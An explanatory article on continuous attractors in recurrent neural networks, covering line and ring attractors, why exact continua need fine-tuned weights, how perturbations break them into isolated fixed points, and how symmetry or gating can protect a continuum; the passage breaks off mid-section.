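# The fine-tuning problem for continuous attractors, and the slow manifolds that trained networks use instead

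## Recurrent networks, fixed points and line attractors

A continuous attractor is a continuum of resting states in a dynamical system, such as a line or a ring. Nearby states flow onto the continuum, and a state on it stays where it is. Neuroscientists use the idea to explain how a circuit of neurons holds a graded quantity, such as the direction an animal is facing, after the signal that set it has gone. Researchers use it to explain the same ability in artificial recurrent networks. But such a continuum exists only when the network's parameters are almost exactly right, and there is little reason to expect a brain or a training algorithm to reach those values. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem.

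### States, flows and time constants

A recurrent network is a set of units whose outputs feed back, through weighted connections, into the same set of units. What it does next therefore depends on what it is doing now as well as on its input. The *state* is the list of all unit activities at one moment, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The *flow* is the rule for how the state changes next. Models of neurons mostly give it in continuous time, as a differential equation:

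dx/dt = f(x)

Here x is the state, and the function f assigns a velocity to every state. Most artificial networks move in steps instead, and the flow is then an update map:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The new state hₜ depends on the previous state and on the current input uₜ. To study memory, one holds the input constant and watches how the state changes. This is a simplification for a circuit in a living brain, since no such circuit is isolated from the rest of the brain. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, therefore require only that the dynamics be "effectively autonomous", meaning that over the period of interest the inputs do not vary and do not favour one candidate memory over another. They also note that most models include only the firing of the neurons and leave out ion channels and chemistry. Even so, the state space of a small vertebrate circuit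 has between a hundred and ten million dimensions.

A *fixed point* is a state that the network does not leave while its input stays constant. In continuous time this means f(x*) = 0; in discrete time, F(h*, u) = h*. Whether a fixed point is useful as a memory depends on how nearby states evolve. The *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of the flow, gives a good linear approximation of the flow near a fixed point. Its entry in row i and column j describes how the velocity of unit i (in discrete time, its next activity) changes with a small change in the activity of unit j.

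An eigenvector of the Jacobian is a direction along which a small displacement changes in size without turning, and the eigenvalue λ gives the rate. Push the state a distance d from the fixed point along such a direction. In continuous time the distance after time t is d·e^(λt), so for negative λ the push dies away. It falls to 1/e of its original size, about 37%, after one time constant:

τ = −1/Re(λ)

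The formula takes the real part because eigenvalues can be complex. The state then spirals, and the imaginary part sets how fast it turns but not how fast it settles. In discrete time every step multiplies the displacement by λ, which gives a time constant, counted in steps, of:

τ = −1/ln|λ|

A displacement decays with a time constant of about 1.4 steps when the eigenvalue λ is 0.5, 9.5 steps at 0.9, 99.5 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The time constant grows without limit as λ approaches 1, or 0 in continuous time. (The two conventions agree because sampling a continuous system every Δt turns λ into e^(λΔt), which is 1 when λ is 0.) At this limiting value, a displacement neither grows nor shrinks, which is called *marginal stability*. Above it, displacements grow and the fixed point is unstable.

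### What makes an attractor continuous

An attractor, in Khona and Fiete's definition, is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A single stable fixed point qualifies. So does a closed loop around which the state circulates for ever, called a limit cycle. For the continuous kind, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a definition in two parts. Take a manifold, that is, a smooth curve or surface, inside the state space. It is a continuous attractor if

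1. every state on it is a fixed point, and
2. those fixed points are marginally stable along the manifold and stable across it.

At every point of the manifold, the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 0 for each direction along the manifold and eigenvalues with negative real parts for all other directions. In discrete time, the eigenvalues along the manifold are 1 and the others have magnitudes below 1. A manifold that is a line, or a piece of one, is called a *line attractor* and suits a quantity with two ends, such as the horizontal position of the eyes. If it closes on itself, it is called a *ring attractor* and suits an angle.

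Ságodi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two units. Each receives a constant drive of 1, each inhibits the other with a weight of −1, and neither can respond below zero:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Both velocities are zero wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither activity is negative, so the fixed points fill the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Adding the equations gives ds/dt = 2 − 2s for the sum s = x₁ + x₂, so the sum approaches 1 with an eigenvalue of −2 and a time constant of one half. Subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ stays constant, because the feedback each unit gets through the other exactly cancels its own decay. The network stores its memory in this difference. For example, a network started at (0.5, 0.3) moves to (0.6, 0.4), which brings the sum to 1 and leaves the difference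 at 0.2.

Two units that only inhibit each other can sustain activity because, as Khona and Fiete point out, inhibiting one's inhibitor is a form of positive feedback, just as mutual excitation is. Two units that excite each other with a weight of +1 and get no drive have the same eigenvalues as the inhibitory pair, 0 and −2, but they store the sum and correct the difference. The term "line attractor" therefore describes a flow, which different wirings can produce. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) shows that a family of line-attractor models can describe a single brain circuit, each with different strengths of excitation and inhibition between its units.

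The second half of the definition, that the fixed points attract nearby states, matters because a continuum of fixed points is easy to build without it. In a linear network that copies its state unchanged from step to step, every state is a fixed point, so the network preserves noise along with the memory. Khona and Fiete observe that such a system could still integrate its input but would have lost error correction and tolerance to noise. In a useful memory, displacements have to decay in nearly every direction and persist in only one or two.

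### The trough and the egg carton

A network whose weights are symmetric (unit i affects unit j as strongly as j affects i) has an energy function, which assigns a height to every state. The network's state always moves downhill without overshooting, like a ball rolling through syrup.

Most classical models of memory have isolated attractors. In a Hopfield network, the standard example, a learning rule strengthens the connections between units that are active together, which makes each stored pattern a local minimum of the network's energy. If the network starts anywhere in the basin around a minimum, its activity settles into that minimum, so it can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. States of higher energy separate any two minima.

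A line attractor is like a trough with a level floor. In the region around the segment, the energy of the network with two inhibitory units is (x₁ + x₂ − 1)²/2, which rises on both sides of the line and is flat along it. The network's state behaves like a ball that rolls down the wall and stops where it reaches the floor. If the ball is then pushed along the floor, it stays at its new position.

A network that stores an angle using twelve attractors, spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, rounds every angle to the nearest of the twelve, with an error of up to 15 degrees. More attractors make the rounding finer, and Khona and Fiete accept that a large number of closely spaced attractors can behave as a continuum in practice. But an exact memory of every angle seems to rule out isolated attractors. Different angles must correspond to different states, or they couldn't be told apart when the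 memory is read out. If the memory is to last indefinitely and the state is to stay at rest throughout, each of those states has to be a fixed point. Angles vary continuously, and if the states that represent them do too, the fixed points form a ring.

Keeping a running total is more demanding. An integrator has to hold the sum of a stream of small inputs, so each input must shift the state a little and the state must then stay shifted. In an egg carton, a ball pushed too weakly to cross the ridge rolls back, so even a hundred such pushes have no lasting effect if they come far enough apart. In the level trough, the ball stays where each push leaves it, so the pushes add up. The two-unit network integrates an input u if u is added to the drive of the first unit and subtracted from the drive of the second. The difference between the units then changes at the rate 2u and stops changing when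 u returns to zero, as long as the state has not run off the end of the segment.

These arguments are not conclusive, because they assume that the memory must last forever and that the network's state must be at rest while it remembers. Neither assumption has to hold. A network may need to remember for only ten seconds, or its state may keep moving in a way that doesn't affect its output.

### From eye position to trained networks

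The best-known version of the idea is based on a brain circuit that controls the eyes. Commands to move the eyes specify a velocity, but the muscles need a position signal. A network in the brainstem and cerebellum, called the neural integrator, produces this signal by adding up velocity over time. Between movements, its activity holds steady at a level that depends on where the eyes point. A person in the dark can hold their eyes still for about 20 seconds, nearly a hundred times longer than the time constant of a single neuron, so this memory must come from something other than the slow responses of individual neurons.

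In *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Seung (1996) reinterpreted existing recordings from this network as evidence for what he called the attractor hypothesis, that the persistent patterns of activity form an attractive line of fixed points in the network's state space. Each point on the line represents one eye position, and a velocity command moves the state along it. Khona and Fiete trace models with a continuum of stable states back to about the time of the first Hopfield networks, well over a decade before Seung's paper. Seung applied the idea to a particular memory in a particular circuit, and later discussions of line attractors usually start from his paper.

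The model relies on the same cancellation as the two-unit network. On its own, neural activity decays to a baseline. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation*, a recent theoretical paper on how such circuits learn, attributes the line of fixed points to positive feedback that offsets this decay. The offset has to be precise, as the builders of these models knew. In *Stability of the Memory of Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* (2000), Seung and three colleagues built a version with more realistic neurons and tuned it carefully to produce a one-dimensional manifold of states with very little drift along it. They called this an approximation to a continuous attractor.

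In *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks* (1997), Seung argued that a network should store each continuously varying object, such as a thing seen from different angles or a digit in different handwriting, as its own continuous attractor rather than as an isolated fixed point. To test whether training could produce such an attractor, he used an artificial network with two layers of 256 units connected in a loop. He showed it 16-by-16-pixel images of a single handwritten digit, each with a randomly placed 9-by-9 patch blanked out. Training adjusted the weights to minimise the squared difference between the intact image and the network's output after one pass around the loop, and later after two. For the digit "two", the first pass restored part of the image and the second sharpened it.

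To find out what the network had learned, Seung computed the eigenvalues of its linearised dynamics. Many were close to 1, and he read this as evidence of an approximate continuous attractor. It is fairly weak evidence for anything stronger, because it shows that certain small displacements decay slowly, not that the states along those directions are fixed points. Seung did not claim that they were, and he warned that the term continuous attractor "is an idealization and should not be taken too literally". If the floor of the trough is not perfectly level, the state drifts slowly along it, and he wrote that this happens in real networks, including trained ones. He even said that the exact locations of the true fixed points were irrelevant to the purpose of learning.

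The term has spread more widely than the warning. According to Ságodi and colleagues, modellers have used continuous attractors to explain eye position, heading, location in space, the accumulation of sensory evidence and working memory in general. Researchers have also used line attractors to explain how trained artificial networks work, including one trained to classify the sentiment of written text. Explaining a network's memory this way implies that the memory will last well beyond the durations the network met in training. An exact line of fixed points would hold a memory that long, but a trough with a slight slope or a few shallow dents would not, though nobody could tell the two apart over a short enough run.

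Why does almost any small change to the network destroy the continuum of fixed points? What do the dynamics look like once it has gone, given that the memory plainly does not vanish with it? And if training produces only the replacement, what should we call it?

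## Why small changes to the weights destroy an exact line attractor

The phrase "fine-tuning" covers two claims that writers often confuse. The first is that a network needs feedback of almost exactly the right strength to hold a memory for much longer than its units can on their own, and that the margin for error shrinks as the memory gets longer. The second is that almost any change to the weights, however small, destroys the continuum of fixed points. The first claim follows from a line of algebra. The second needs a more general argument about typical flows, and it implies nothing about how quickly a memory fails.

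### The margin for a memory of 20 seconds

The simplest case is a single unit that excites itself. *The autapse* studies exactly this, one neuron with a synapse onto itself, as an abstraction of models in which a whole population shares the feedback. Let x be the unit's activity, τ its time constant and w the strength of its self-excitation:

τ dx/dt = −x + wx

The term −x is the leak, which pulls the activity towards zero, and wx is the feedback that replaces what has leaked. Together they make x decay exponentially, with an effective time constant of:

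τ_eff = τ/(1 − w)

The table gives the result for two values of τ. The slowest known synapses have a time constant of about 100 ms, and fast excitatory ones are closer to 5 ms.

| Feedback weight w | Effective time constant, τ = 100 ms | Effective time constant, τ = 5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 0.05 s |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.995 | 20 s | 1 s |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 5 s |
| 0.99975 | 400 s | 20 s |

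At w = 1 the feedback exactly replaces what leaks away, so every value of x is a fixed point. When w is above 1, the activity grows. At w = 1.005, with τ = 100 ms, it increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 seconds until a limit outside the equation, such as the neuron's maximum firing rate, stops it. *Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback of the stability* describes the same two failures for neural circuits in general, with activity leaking away when there is too little feedback and growing uncontrollably when there is too much.

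An effective time constant of 20 seconds is a fairly lax standard for holding the eyes still that long, since only 37% of the original value remains after 20 seconds. Eyes that start 20 degrees from centre would begin to drift back at one degree per second. If the stored value has to stay within 10% of the original for the whole 20 seconds, w must lie between 0.99947 and 1.00048, a range about a tenth of a percent wide.

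The same formula applies to models of the oculomotor integrator. Seung relied on learning mechanisms that "precisely tune positive feedback", and Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues calculated the precision required in *Model for a robust neural integrator* (2002). They write the drift time constant as τ_f/ε, where τ_f is the time constant of the feedback and ε is the mistuning of the synapses (1 − w in the formula above). They conclude that even with synapses as slow as 100 ms, the observed stability of gaze requires synaptic strengths accurate to better than 1%. *Robust persistent neural activity in a model integrator with multiple hysteretic dendrites* (2003) gives the same figure for earlier models based on tuned feedback.

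Slow synapses loosen the tuning requirement, as *Stability of the memory of eye position in a recurrent network* (2000) notes of its own network. For a 20-second time constant, the table gives a tolerance of one part in 4,000 with 5 ms synapses and one part in 200 with 100 ms synapses. But Koulakov and colleagues doubted that any physiological mechanism could achieve even the second, which is twenty times looser.

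### Which quantity has to be accurate

An accuracy of 1% sounds like a demand on every synapse. It isn't quite that. MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that the figure refers to one eigenvalue of the weight matrix, the one that should equal 1. In a linear network with weight matrix W,

τ dx/dt = −x + Wx

a pattern of activity that is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ behaves just like the single unit with w = λ. The Jacobian of this flow is (W − I)/τ, where I is the identity matrix, so an eigenvalue of 1 in the weights is an eigenvalue of 0 in the Jacobian.

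Individual weights can have larger errors than this accuracy requirement suggests if the errors are independent, but not if all the weights share the same error. Suppose 40 neurons all excite one another, and themselves, equally strongly, with a total feedback gain of 1. (MacNeil and Eliasmith's model also has 40 neurons, roughly the number in the goldfish integrator.) If every connection has its own random error with a standard deviation of 10%, the errors largely cancel, and the eigenvalue shifts by only about 0.25%. The memory would then have a time constant of about 40 seconds. But if something weakens all the connections together by 1%, the eigenvalue falls by the full 1% and the time constant drops to 10 seconds.

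Nonlinear neurons also make the problem harder. In a linear network, only one number has to be right for the continuum to extend along the whole eigenvector. Real neurons have thresholds and saturate, so their feedback is a curved function of the stored value. MacNeil and Eliasmith plot the eye position that the feedback represents against the actual eye position. A perfect integrator gives a straight line through the origin with slope 1. If the slope is below 1, the stored position drifts towards zero, and if it is above 1, the position drifts away from zero. For an exact continuum, the curve has to lie on the slope-1 line at every position, and each position is a separate condition.

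Their own network doesn't meet these conditions. They chose its weights by least squares to give the best linear readout of eye position over a range of 100 degrees, and the root-mean-square error was still 0.134 degrees. They conclude that a perfect attractor cannot be achieved at all eye positions. Seung and his three colleagues faced the same difficulty with their network, and tuned its feedback so that the threshold and the saturation would compensate for each other. They write in their abstract that graded persistence is "not a generic property of the network architecture", where "generic" is close to a technical term.

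### Structural stability

A flow is *structurally stable* if every sufficiently small change to it leaves its qualitative picture unchanged. Two flows have the same qualitative picture if stretching and bending the state space, without tearing it, can turn the trajectories of one into those of the other, running in the same direction. This preserves the number of fixed points and which of them are stable, but not speeds or exact positions.

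A change is usually defined as small if it changes both the velocities and their first derivatives only slightly everywhere in the region of interest. Ságodi and colleagues use a definition of this kind. The derivatives must be bounded too because the velocity near a stable fixed point is already close to zero, so a ripple with a tiny height but a steep slope could create several new fixed points there.

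The single unit shows how this differs from the accuracy claim. At w = 0.995, its only fixed point is a stable one at zero. Changing w to 0.994 or adding a weak constant input alters the speed of the decay or moves the fixed point slightly, but there is still one stable fixed point, so the flow is structurally stable. The same is true if w is lowered to 0.95, although the memory then lasts 2 seconds instead of 20. At w = 1, every state is a fixed point, and lowering w by one part in a trillion removes all of them except zero. That changes the qualitative picture completely, even though the time constant of the decay, for τ = 100 ms, would be about 3,000 years.

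So we can't judge how good a memory is from its structural stability alone. But because an exact continuum of fixed points is structurally unstable, we shouldn't expect to find one in a network unless someone has set its parameters exactly.

### Why a typical change leaves only isolated fixed points

The single unit is linear and has only one weight, so it might be a special case. The general argument runs as follows.

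1. On a continuous attractor the velocity is zero at every point.
2. A change to the weights adds a small velocity at every point, and in general part of this velocity points along the continuum.
3. Nothing in the original flow opposes motion along the continuum, because displacements in that direction are marginally stable.
4. The state can therefore rest only where the added velocity along the continuum happens to be zero, and for a typical change this is true at isolated points or nowhere.

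The part of the added velocity that points across the continuum does much less harm. The original flow pulls the state back in that direction, and a slightly displaced state, where the pull and the push balance, takes the place of the old one. In terms of the trough, a sideways push moves the floor over by a small amount, while a push along the trough tilts it. (That the displaced floor is still a smooth, unbroken curve is the content of a theorem on the persistence of manifolds.)

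Let y be the position along the continuum and g(y) the velocity that the weight change adds there. If g is zero at y₀, it typically has a nonzero slope g′(y₀) there. Near y₀, g(y) is then approximately g′(y₀)(y − y₀), which is zero only at y₀, so the zero is isolated. A zero with no slope would require g(y) = 0 and g′(y) = 0 at the same y, and two equations in one unknown typically have no solution. Where such a zero does exist, as when the graph of g just touches the axis, raising or lowering the graph even slightly either removes the zero or splits it into two ordinary ones. For a whole interval of fixed points, g and its slope would both have to be zero at every point of the interval.

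The same counting works in a network of any size. In a network of d units, the d unknown activities at a fixed point must satisfy d equations, each setting one unit's velocity to 0. A solution is isolated if the Jacobian at that point has no eigenvalue of 0. Requiring an eigenvalue of 0 adds one equation without adding an unknown. Every one of the infinitely many points on a line attractor satisfies this extra equation.

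Mathematicians call a property *generic* if it holds for all flows outside a negligible set. A common precise definition requires that an arbitrarily small change can give the property to any flow that lacks it, and that a flow with the property keeps it under every sufficiently small change. Having only isolated fixed points, none with an eigenvalue of 0, is generic in this sense for flows on a bounded region. For a network with finitely many weights and biases, it is often more natural to ask what happens when the change is random.

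For a common class of networks the answer is rigorous. Suppose that

dx/dt = −x + φ(Wx + b)

where φ is a smooth response function that acts on each unit separately and b is the list of biases, meaning the constant drives to the units. Write h = Wx + b for the units' total inputs. At a fixed point x = φ(h), and therefore b = h − Wφ(h). The right-hand side is a smooth map from total inputs to biases. Sard's theorem, a standard result in differential topology, implies that the points where the Jacobian of such a map has an eigenvalue of 0 land on a set of biases with zero volume. These points are exactly the fixed points of the network that have an eigenvalue of 0. So whatever W is, biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution leave only isolated fixed points, with probability 1. A designer can choose the weights with perfect care, and random biases will still destroy the continuum.

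Koulakov and colleagues make the argument graphically, without a theorem. One curve shows the firing rate of an isolated unit as a function of the current it receives. A second curve, on the same axes, shows the current that the feedback supplies at each firing rate. The network has a fixed point wherever the curves meet. Two curves normally cross at isolated points, but a continuum of fixed points requires them to coincide along a whole stretch. If one of them then tilts even slightly, the overlap shrinks to a single crossing, and the activity drifts to that point.

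All this holds only for typical changes. A change confined to a small region of state space leaves the fixed points outside that region intact. Ságodi and colleagues tried such local changes on ring attractors, and part of the continuum survived in every case. But changes to the weights are seldom local, because a weight affects the flow wherever the unit it comes from is active. A more serious objection is that a network's symmetry or architecture may prevent the harmful changes. Memming, in *Bringing back Continuous Attractors* (2024), a short essay by one of Ságodi's co-authors, gives reasons to expect unconstrained changes. Synapses fluctuate constantly, and the learning rules that modify them are noisy. Artificial networks train on noisy gradients and accumulate numerical errors. He concludes that continuous attractors that need fine-tuning "cannot exist in the wild", and that any that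 arose by a miracle would not last long.

### Two lines that have to coincide

The two-unit network from *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, in which each unit receives a drive of 1 and inhibits the other with a weight of −1, is small enough to work through every possible outcome. In matrix form it is

dx/dt = −x + [Wx + b]₊, with W = [0, −1; −1, 0] and b = [1; 1]

where the brackets with a plus sign replace any negative drive with zero. As long as both drives are positive, the first unit is at rest on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The second unit is at rest on a line of its own, which happens to be the same one. The fixed points of the network are the states that lie on both lines, so they fill the whole segment. This is Koulakov and colleagues' overlap of two curves in its simplest form. Two lines in a plane coincide only if their slopes and their intercepts both match, which puts two exact conditions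 on the network's six parameters (four weights and two biases).

Suppose first that both inhibitory weights change from −1 to −(1 + d). The lines become x₁ + (1 + d)x₂ = 1 and (1 + d)x₁ + x₂ = 1, which have different slopes and cross at a single point, where the two activities are equal. While both units are active, the difference u = x₁ − x₂, which holds the memory, obeys:

du/dt = d·u

This is equivalent to the single self-exciting unit with w = 1 + d. If d is negative, the units inhibit each other too weakly to make up for their own decay, and u shrinks to zero from any starting value. The network therefore has one stable fixed point and eventually loses any value it stored. For d = −0.01, the time constant of this decay is 100 times that of a unit, or 10 seconds for units with a 100 ms time constant.

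If d is positive, u moves away from zero until one unit silences the other. The crossing point is now a *saddle*, a fixed point that attracts states from some directions and repels them in others. The two ends of the old segment, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are stable. A network that could store any value between −1 and 1 now retains only the value's sign. This loss is also slow when d is small. For d = 0.01, a stored difference of 0.2 takes about 160 time constants to grow to 1.

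Changing a bias has a different effect. Add a small positive amount c to the first bias. The lines are then x₁ + x₂ = 1 + c and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which are parallel and never meet, so between the ends there is no fixed point at all. The difference obeys

du/dt = c

and slides at constant speed until the second unit falls silent, at (1 + c, 0). With c = 0.01 a state in the middle of the segment takes about 100 time constants to get there. A negative c sends every state to the other end. Here the network eventually forgets everything, including the sign.

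For random changes to all four weights, Ságodi and colleagues calculate that the result is a single stable fixed point with probability 3/4, and two stable points separated by a saddle with probability 1/4. One can see why from the velocity at the two ends. Let εᵢⱼ be the change in the weight from unit j to unit i. At the end (1, 0) only the first unit is active, so the change adds ε₁₁ to its velocity and ε₂₁ to the velocity of the second unit. The difference u therefore moves at the rate ε₁₁ − ε₂₁. At (0, 1) it moves at the rate ε₁₂ − ε₂₂. For small changes, the velocity at points in between is a weighted average of the velocities at the ends. This leaves four cases:

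- u increases at both ends, and every state slides to (1, 0);
- u decreases at both ends, and every state slides to (0, 1);
- the flow at both ends points inwards, and one stable point forms between them;
- the flow at both ends points outwards, and the two ends are stable with a saddle between them.

If the four changes are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, every case has a probability of 1/4. Three of them have a single fixed point, which gives the 3/4. (The inequalities in the paper's supplement for these cases have a sign reversed, but the probabilities are right.)

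The line survives if the velocity is zero at both ends, which requires ε₁₁ = ε₂₁ and ε₁₂ = ε₂₂. This means that each unit's effect on itself and its effect on the other unit must change by the same amount. For example, if both weights from the first unit increase by 0.05, both lines of rest become 0.95x₁ + x₂ = 1, so they still coincide. Infinitely many such changes exist, but if the four changes are independent random numbers, the probability that they satisfy both equalities exactly is zero.

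### Rings

A ring has no ends for the state to run into, so the possibilities are slightly different. Ságodi and colleagues' simplest example describes a state by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ:

dr/dt = r(1 − r), dθ/dt = 0

The first equation draws every state except the origin to the circle r = 1, and the second keeps the angle constant. If a small change turns the second equation into dθ/dt = ε sin 3θ, with ε positive, the velocity along the circle is zero at only six angles. The fixed points at 60, 180 and 300 degrees are stable, those at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are saddles, and each stored angle drifts to the nearest stable one. If the second equation becomes dθ/dt = ε instead, the circle has no fixed points and becomes a limit cycle.

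A small change to the weights typically has one of only two effects on a ring attractor. The velocity varies continuously around the ring, so it must change sign an even number of times. Stable points and saddles alternate where the sign changes, and if it never changes, the state circulates around the ring.

Researchers have built several more realistic ring attractors by hand, mostly to explain how animals keep track of their heading. Ságodi and colleagues examined how robust they are. One is a model of the fruit fly's internal compass by Noorman and colleagues, which can form an exact ring attractor with very few neurons. In the version with six, each neuron has a preferred heading and the headings are 60 degrees apart. Before division by the number of neurons, the weight between neurons with preferred headings θⱼ and θₖ is

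J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

with J_E = 4 and J_I = −2.4. Each neuron therefore excites itself and inhibits all the others, most strongly those whose preferred headings are furthest from its own. The network settles into a bump of activity centred on the current heading, and its fixed points form a hexagon in state space.

This continuum needs the same kind of tuning as the single unit, in this case of J_E. When three neighbouring neurons are active, a small shift of the bump raises the activity of one outer neuron and lowers that of the other. The weights give this pattern of changes a feedback gain of J_E/4. At J_E = 4, the gain is exactly 1 and the bump stays where it is, but lowering J_E to 3.96 reduces the gain to 0.99, and the bump drifts back to the preferred heading of its middle neuron.

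Ságodi and colleagues added an independent random number, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/100, to every weight. They then looked for fixed points under every possible combination of active and silent neurons. The hexagon of fixed points had broken up into between 2 and 12 isolated ones, which came in pairs of one stable point and one saddle.

When they kept the direction of the change in weight space fixed and varied only its size, they were surprised that the number of fixed points stayed the same over a range of sizes. By the general argument, if a change of size ε adds a velocity of roughly ε·g(θ) along the ring, the fixed points lie where g is zero, whatever the value of ε. A smaller error in the weights therefore slows the drift to the same few headings, but doesn't let the network hold more headings in the long run.

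Other designs lack the continuum even before the weights change. The traditional bump model connects neurons around a ring with strengths that fall off with distance along a bell curve. It has a continuum of fixed points only in the limit of a very large network. Ságodi's group found that a finite network of N neurons has N stable fixed points around the ring, with a saddle between each pair of neighbours. The number of fixed points can change with the size of a perturbation. This also fits the argument, because the finite network already has a small velocity along the ring, and perturbations of different sizes combine with it differently.

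Low-rank networks, whose structured weights derive from a few pairs of vectors with one entry per unit, also have an exact ring only at infinite size. Two pairs are enough for a ring attractor if certain overlaps between the vectors are exactly right. Each overlap is an average over units, so when the entries are random, it has a sampling error of order 1/√N in a network of N units, or about 3% for a thousand units. The finite network is therefore a perturbed copy of the infinite one, even if its designer has made no mistake. In simulations, Ságodi and colleagues found rings with 4, 8 or 12 fixed points, and in one case a limit cycle. In very small networks, the ring disappeared.

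In another method, the designer chooses a few states and solves for weights that make them fixed points with prescribed eigenvalues. Ságodi and colleagues used it to build networks of ten neurons, prescribing three equally spaced points on a ring. The method guarantees nothing about the states in between, and the resulting rings can again contain separate stable points and saddles. The rings also lacked the attraction that a useful memory needs. In one network, states displaced by 0.01 within the plane of the ring returned to it, but a displacement of 0.00001 out of the plane was typically enough to make the state leave permanently.

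## Networks that hold a continuum without precise weights

The argument that a continuum breaks up into isolated fixed points assumes that the flow changes in a typical way, which adds some velocity along the continuum. A designer can avoid this by choosing a family of networks in which every network has zero velocity along its continuum, whatever its weights. The continuum then needs no tuning, although a change that takes the network out of the family can still destroy it.

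### Symmetry

Take a network of two units whose update multiplies the state by a number that depends only on its distance r from the origin:

F(x) = m(r)·x

The update can change the distance r but not the angle. Every state at a distance where m(r) = 1 is a fixed point, so the fixed points fill a circle. With m(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r, the circle has a radius of 1 and attracts nearby states, because a small error in r halves at every step. Changing 1.5 to 1.49 shrinks the radius to 0.98, but every point on the circle is still fixed. The counting argument from the previous section still applies, but only to r. The two equations for a fixed point reduce to one, m(r) = 1, whose solutions are isolated values of r, as expected, and each value gives a whole circle of fixed points.

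What protects the circle is that rotating the state before the update has the same effect as rotating it afterwards. The general property is called *equivariance*:

F(g·x) = g·F(x)

Here g is any member of a group G, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations of a plane. If the group is continuous, neutral directions follow from a single differentiation:

1. Let g_s be the rotation by a small angle s, and let A(x) be the velocity of the state g_s·x as s increases from 0.
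2. By equivariance, F(g_s·x) = g_s·F(x) for every s.
3. Differentiate both sides with respect to s at s = 0. The left side becomes DF(x)A(x), where DF is the Jacobian of the update, and the right side becomes A(F(x)).
4. At a fixed point F(x) = x, so DF(x)A(x) = A(x).

The last line shows that A(x) is an eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue exactly 1. The derivation doesn't involve the weights, so they don't have to be accurate.

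Mathematicians have long known this identity. Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, applies it to networks that receive input and whose state is moving. Step 3 holds for any state, so a displacement that starts as A(x) at the first state becomes, after any number of steps, A(x) at the last state. If the length of A(x) stays between two positive bounds, the displacement can't shrink to zero or grow without limit, however long the network runs.

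The number of protected directions is dim(G/H), where H contains the transformations that leave the state unchanged. For one angle, G has dimension 1 and only the trivial rotation leaves the state unchanged, so there is one protected direction. Rotations in three dimensions form a group of dimension 3. If the state is a point on a sphere, rotating about the axis through that point leaves it in place, so H has dimension 1 and there are two protected directions, matching the dimension of the sphere's surface. A network that stores eight angles on eight separate circles has eight protected directions, but if one circle shrinks to a point, rotating it has no effect and only seven remain. In several families of symmetric systems, Mo found that the number of numerically computed growth rates near zero matched the formula.

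The theorem requires the update to be smooth and equivariant for every input the network may receive. In a network that stores heading, a turning-speed signal meets this requirement because it turns every stored angle by the same amount, but a landmark that pulls the stored angle towards north violates it. The state must also stay in a bounded region, and the number of independent directions in A(x) must stay constant as the state evolves. Even under these conditions, the theorem does not guarantee that states off the continuum return to it, so the designer has to arrange the attraction separately.

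The state of a rotationally symmetric network can still drift. The symmetry rules out a velocity that varies with angle, such as dθ/dt = ε sin 3θ, but permits a constant one, dθ/dt = ε. All stored angles then rotate at the same rate, which preserves the differences between them, but decoding the original angle requires knowing how much time has passed. If the network also has a mirror symmetry that swaps θ and −θ, the common velocity must equal its own negative, so it is zero.

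A finite symmetry group does not guarantee a continuous attractor, because it contains no arbitrarily small transformations to differentiate with respect to. This explains why the six-neuron model of the fly's compass needs J_E = 4 exactly, even though its weights depend only on differences in preferred heading. Its rotational symmetry covers only multiples of 60 degrees, so the flow at 10 degrees is the same as the flow at 70 degrees, but both can still push the bump around the ring.

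Mo also tested which changes a continuous symmetry can withstand, using six networks that were trained to integrate an angle and had a rotational symmetry built into their equations. He made 90 altered networks by adding random noise to every trainable parameter, at relative sizes between 0.01% and 1%. All of them remained equivariant to within about 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding error of the arithmetic. Weight errors that keep the symmetry can change how quickly the state returns to the ring, but they can't make the dynamics differ between angles. Adding a small term that breaks the symmetry can make them differ, and the memory then starts to drift or settles at a few values.

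How much this helps depends on what enforces the symmetry. In software, one stored number can serve as many weights, so an error in it changes them all equally. A brain has a separate synapse for each connection, and independent errors in those synapses break the symmetry. Can and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Emergence of memory manifolds*, therefore count special symmetries as another form of fine-tuning and look for a continuum in networks with random weights instead.

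### Frozen stabilisation

Their basic model is a network of N units, each with a gate that can stop it from changing:

dh/dt = σ(Wh) ⊙ [−h + Jφ(h)]

The list h holds the states of the units, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The expression in square brackets describes an ordinary recurrent network with weights J and output function φ(h) = tanh(gh), where the gain g sets how steeply a unit's output rises with its state. A second weight matrix W controls the gates, which are given by σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−αx)). For a very large α, a gate is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if its input is negative. All the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/N, so neither matrix has any symmetry.

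At any moment about half the gates are at 0, and those units are frozen. Their rate of change is zero whatever the brackets contain. The other units are active and obey

dhᵃ/dt = −hᵃ + Jᵃφ(hᵃ) + β

where β is the input they get from the frozen units. Since the frozen units don't change, β is constant.

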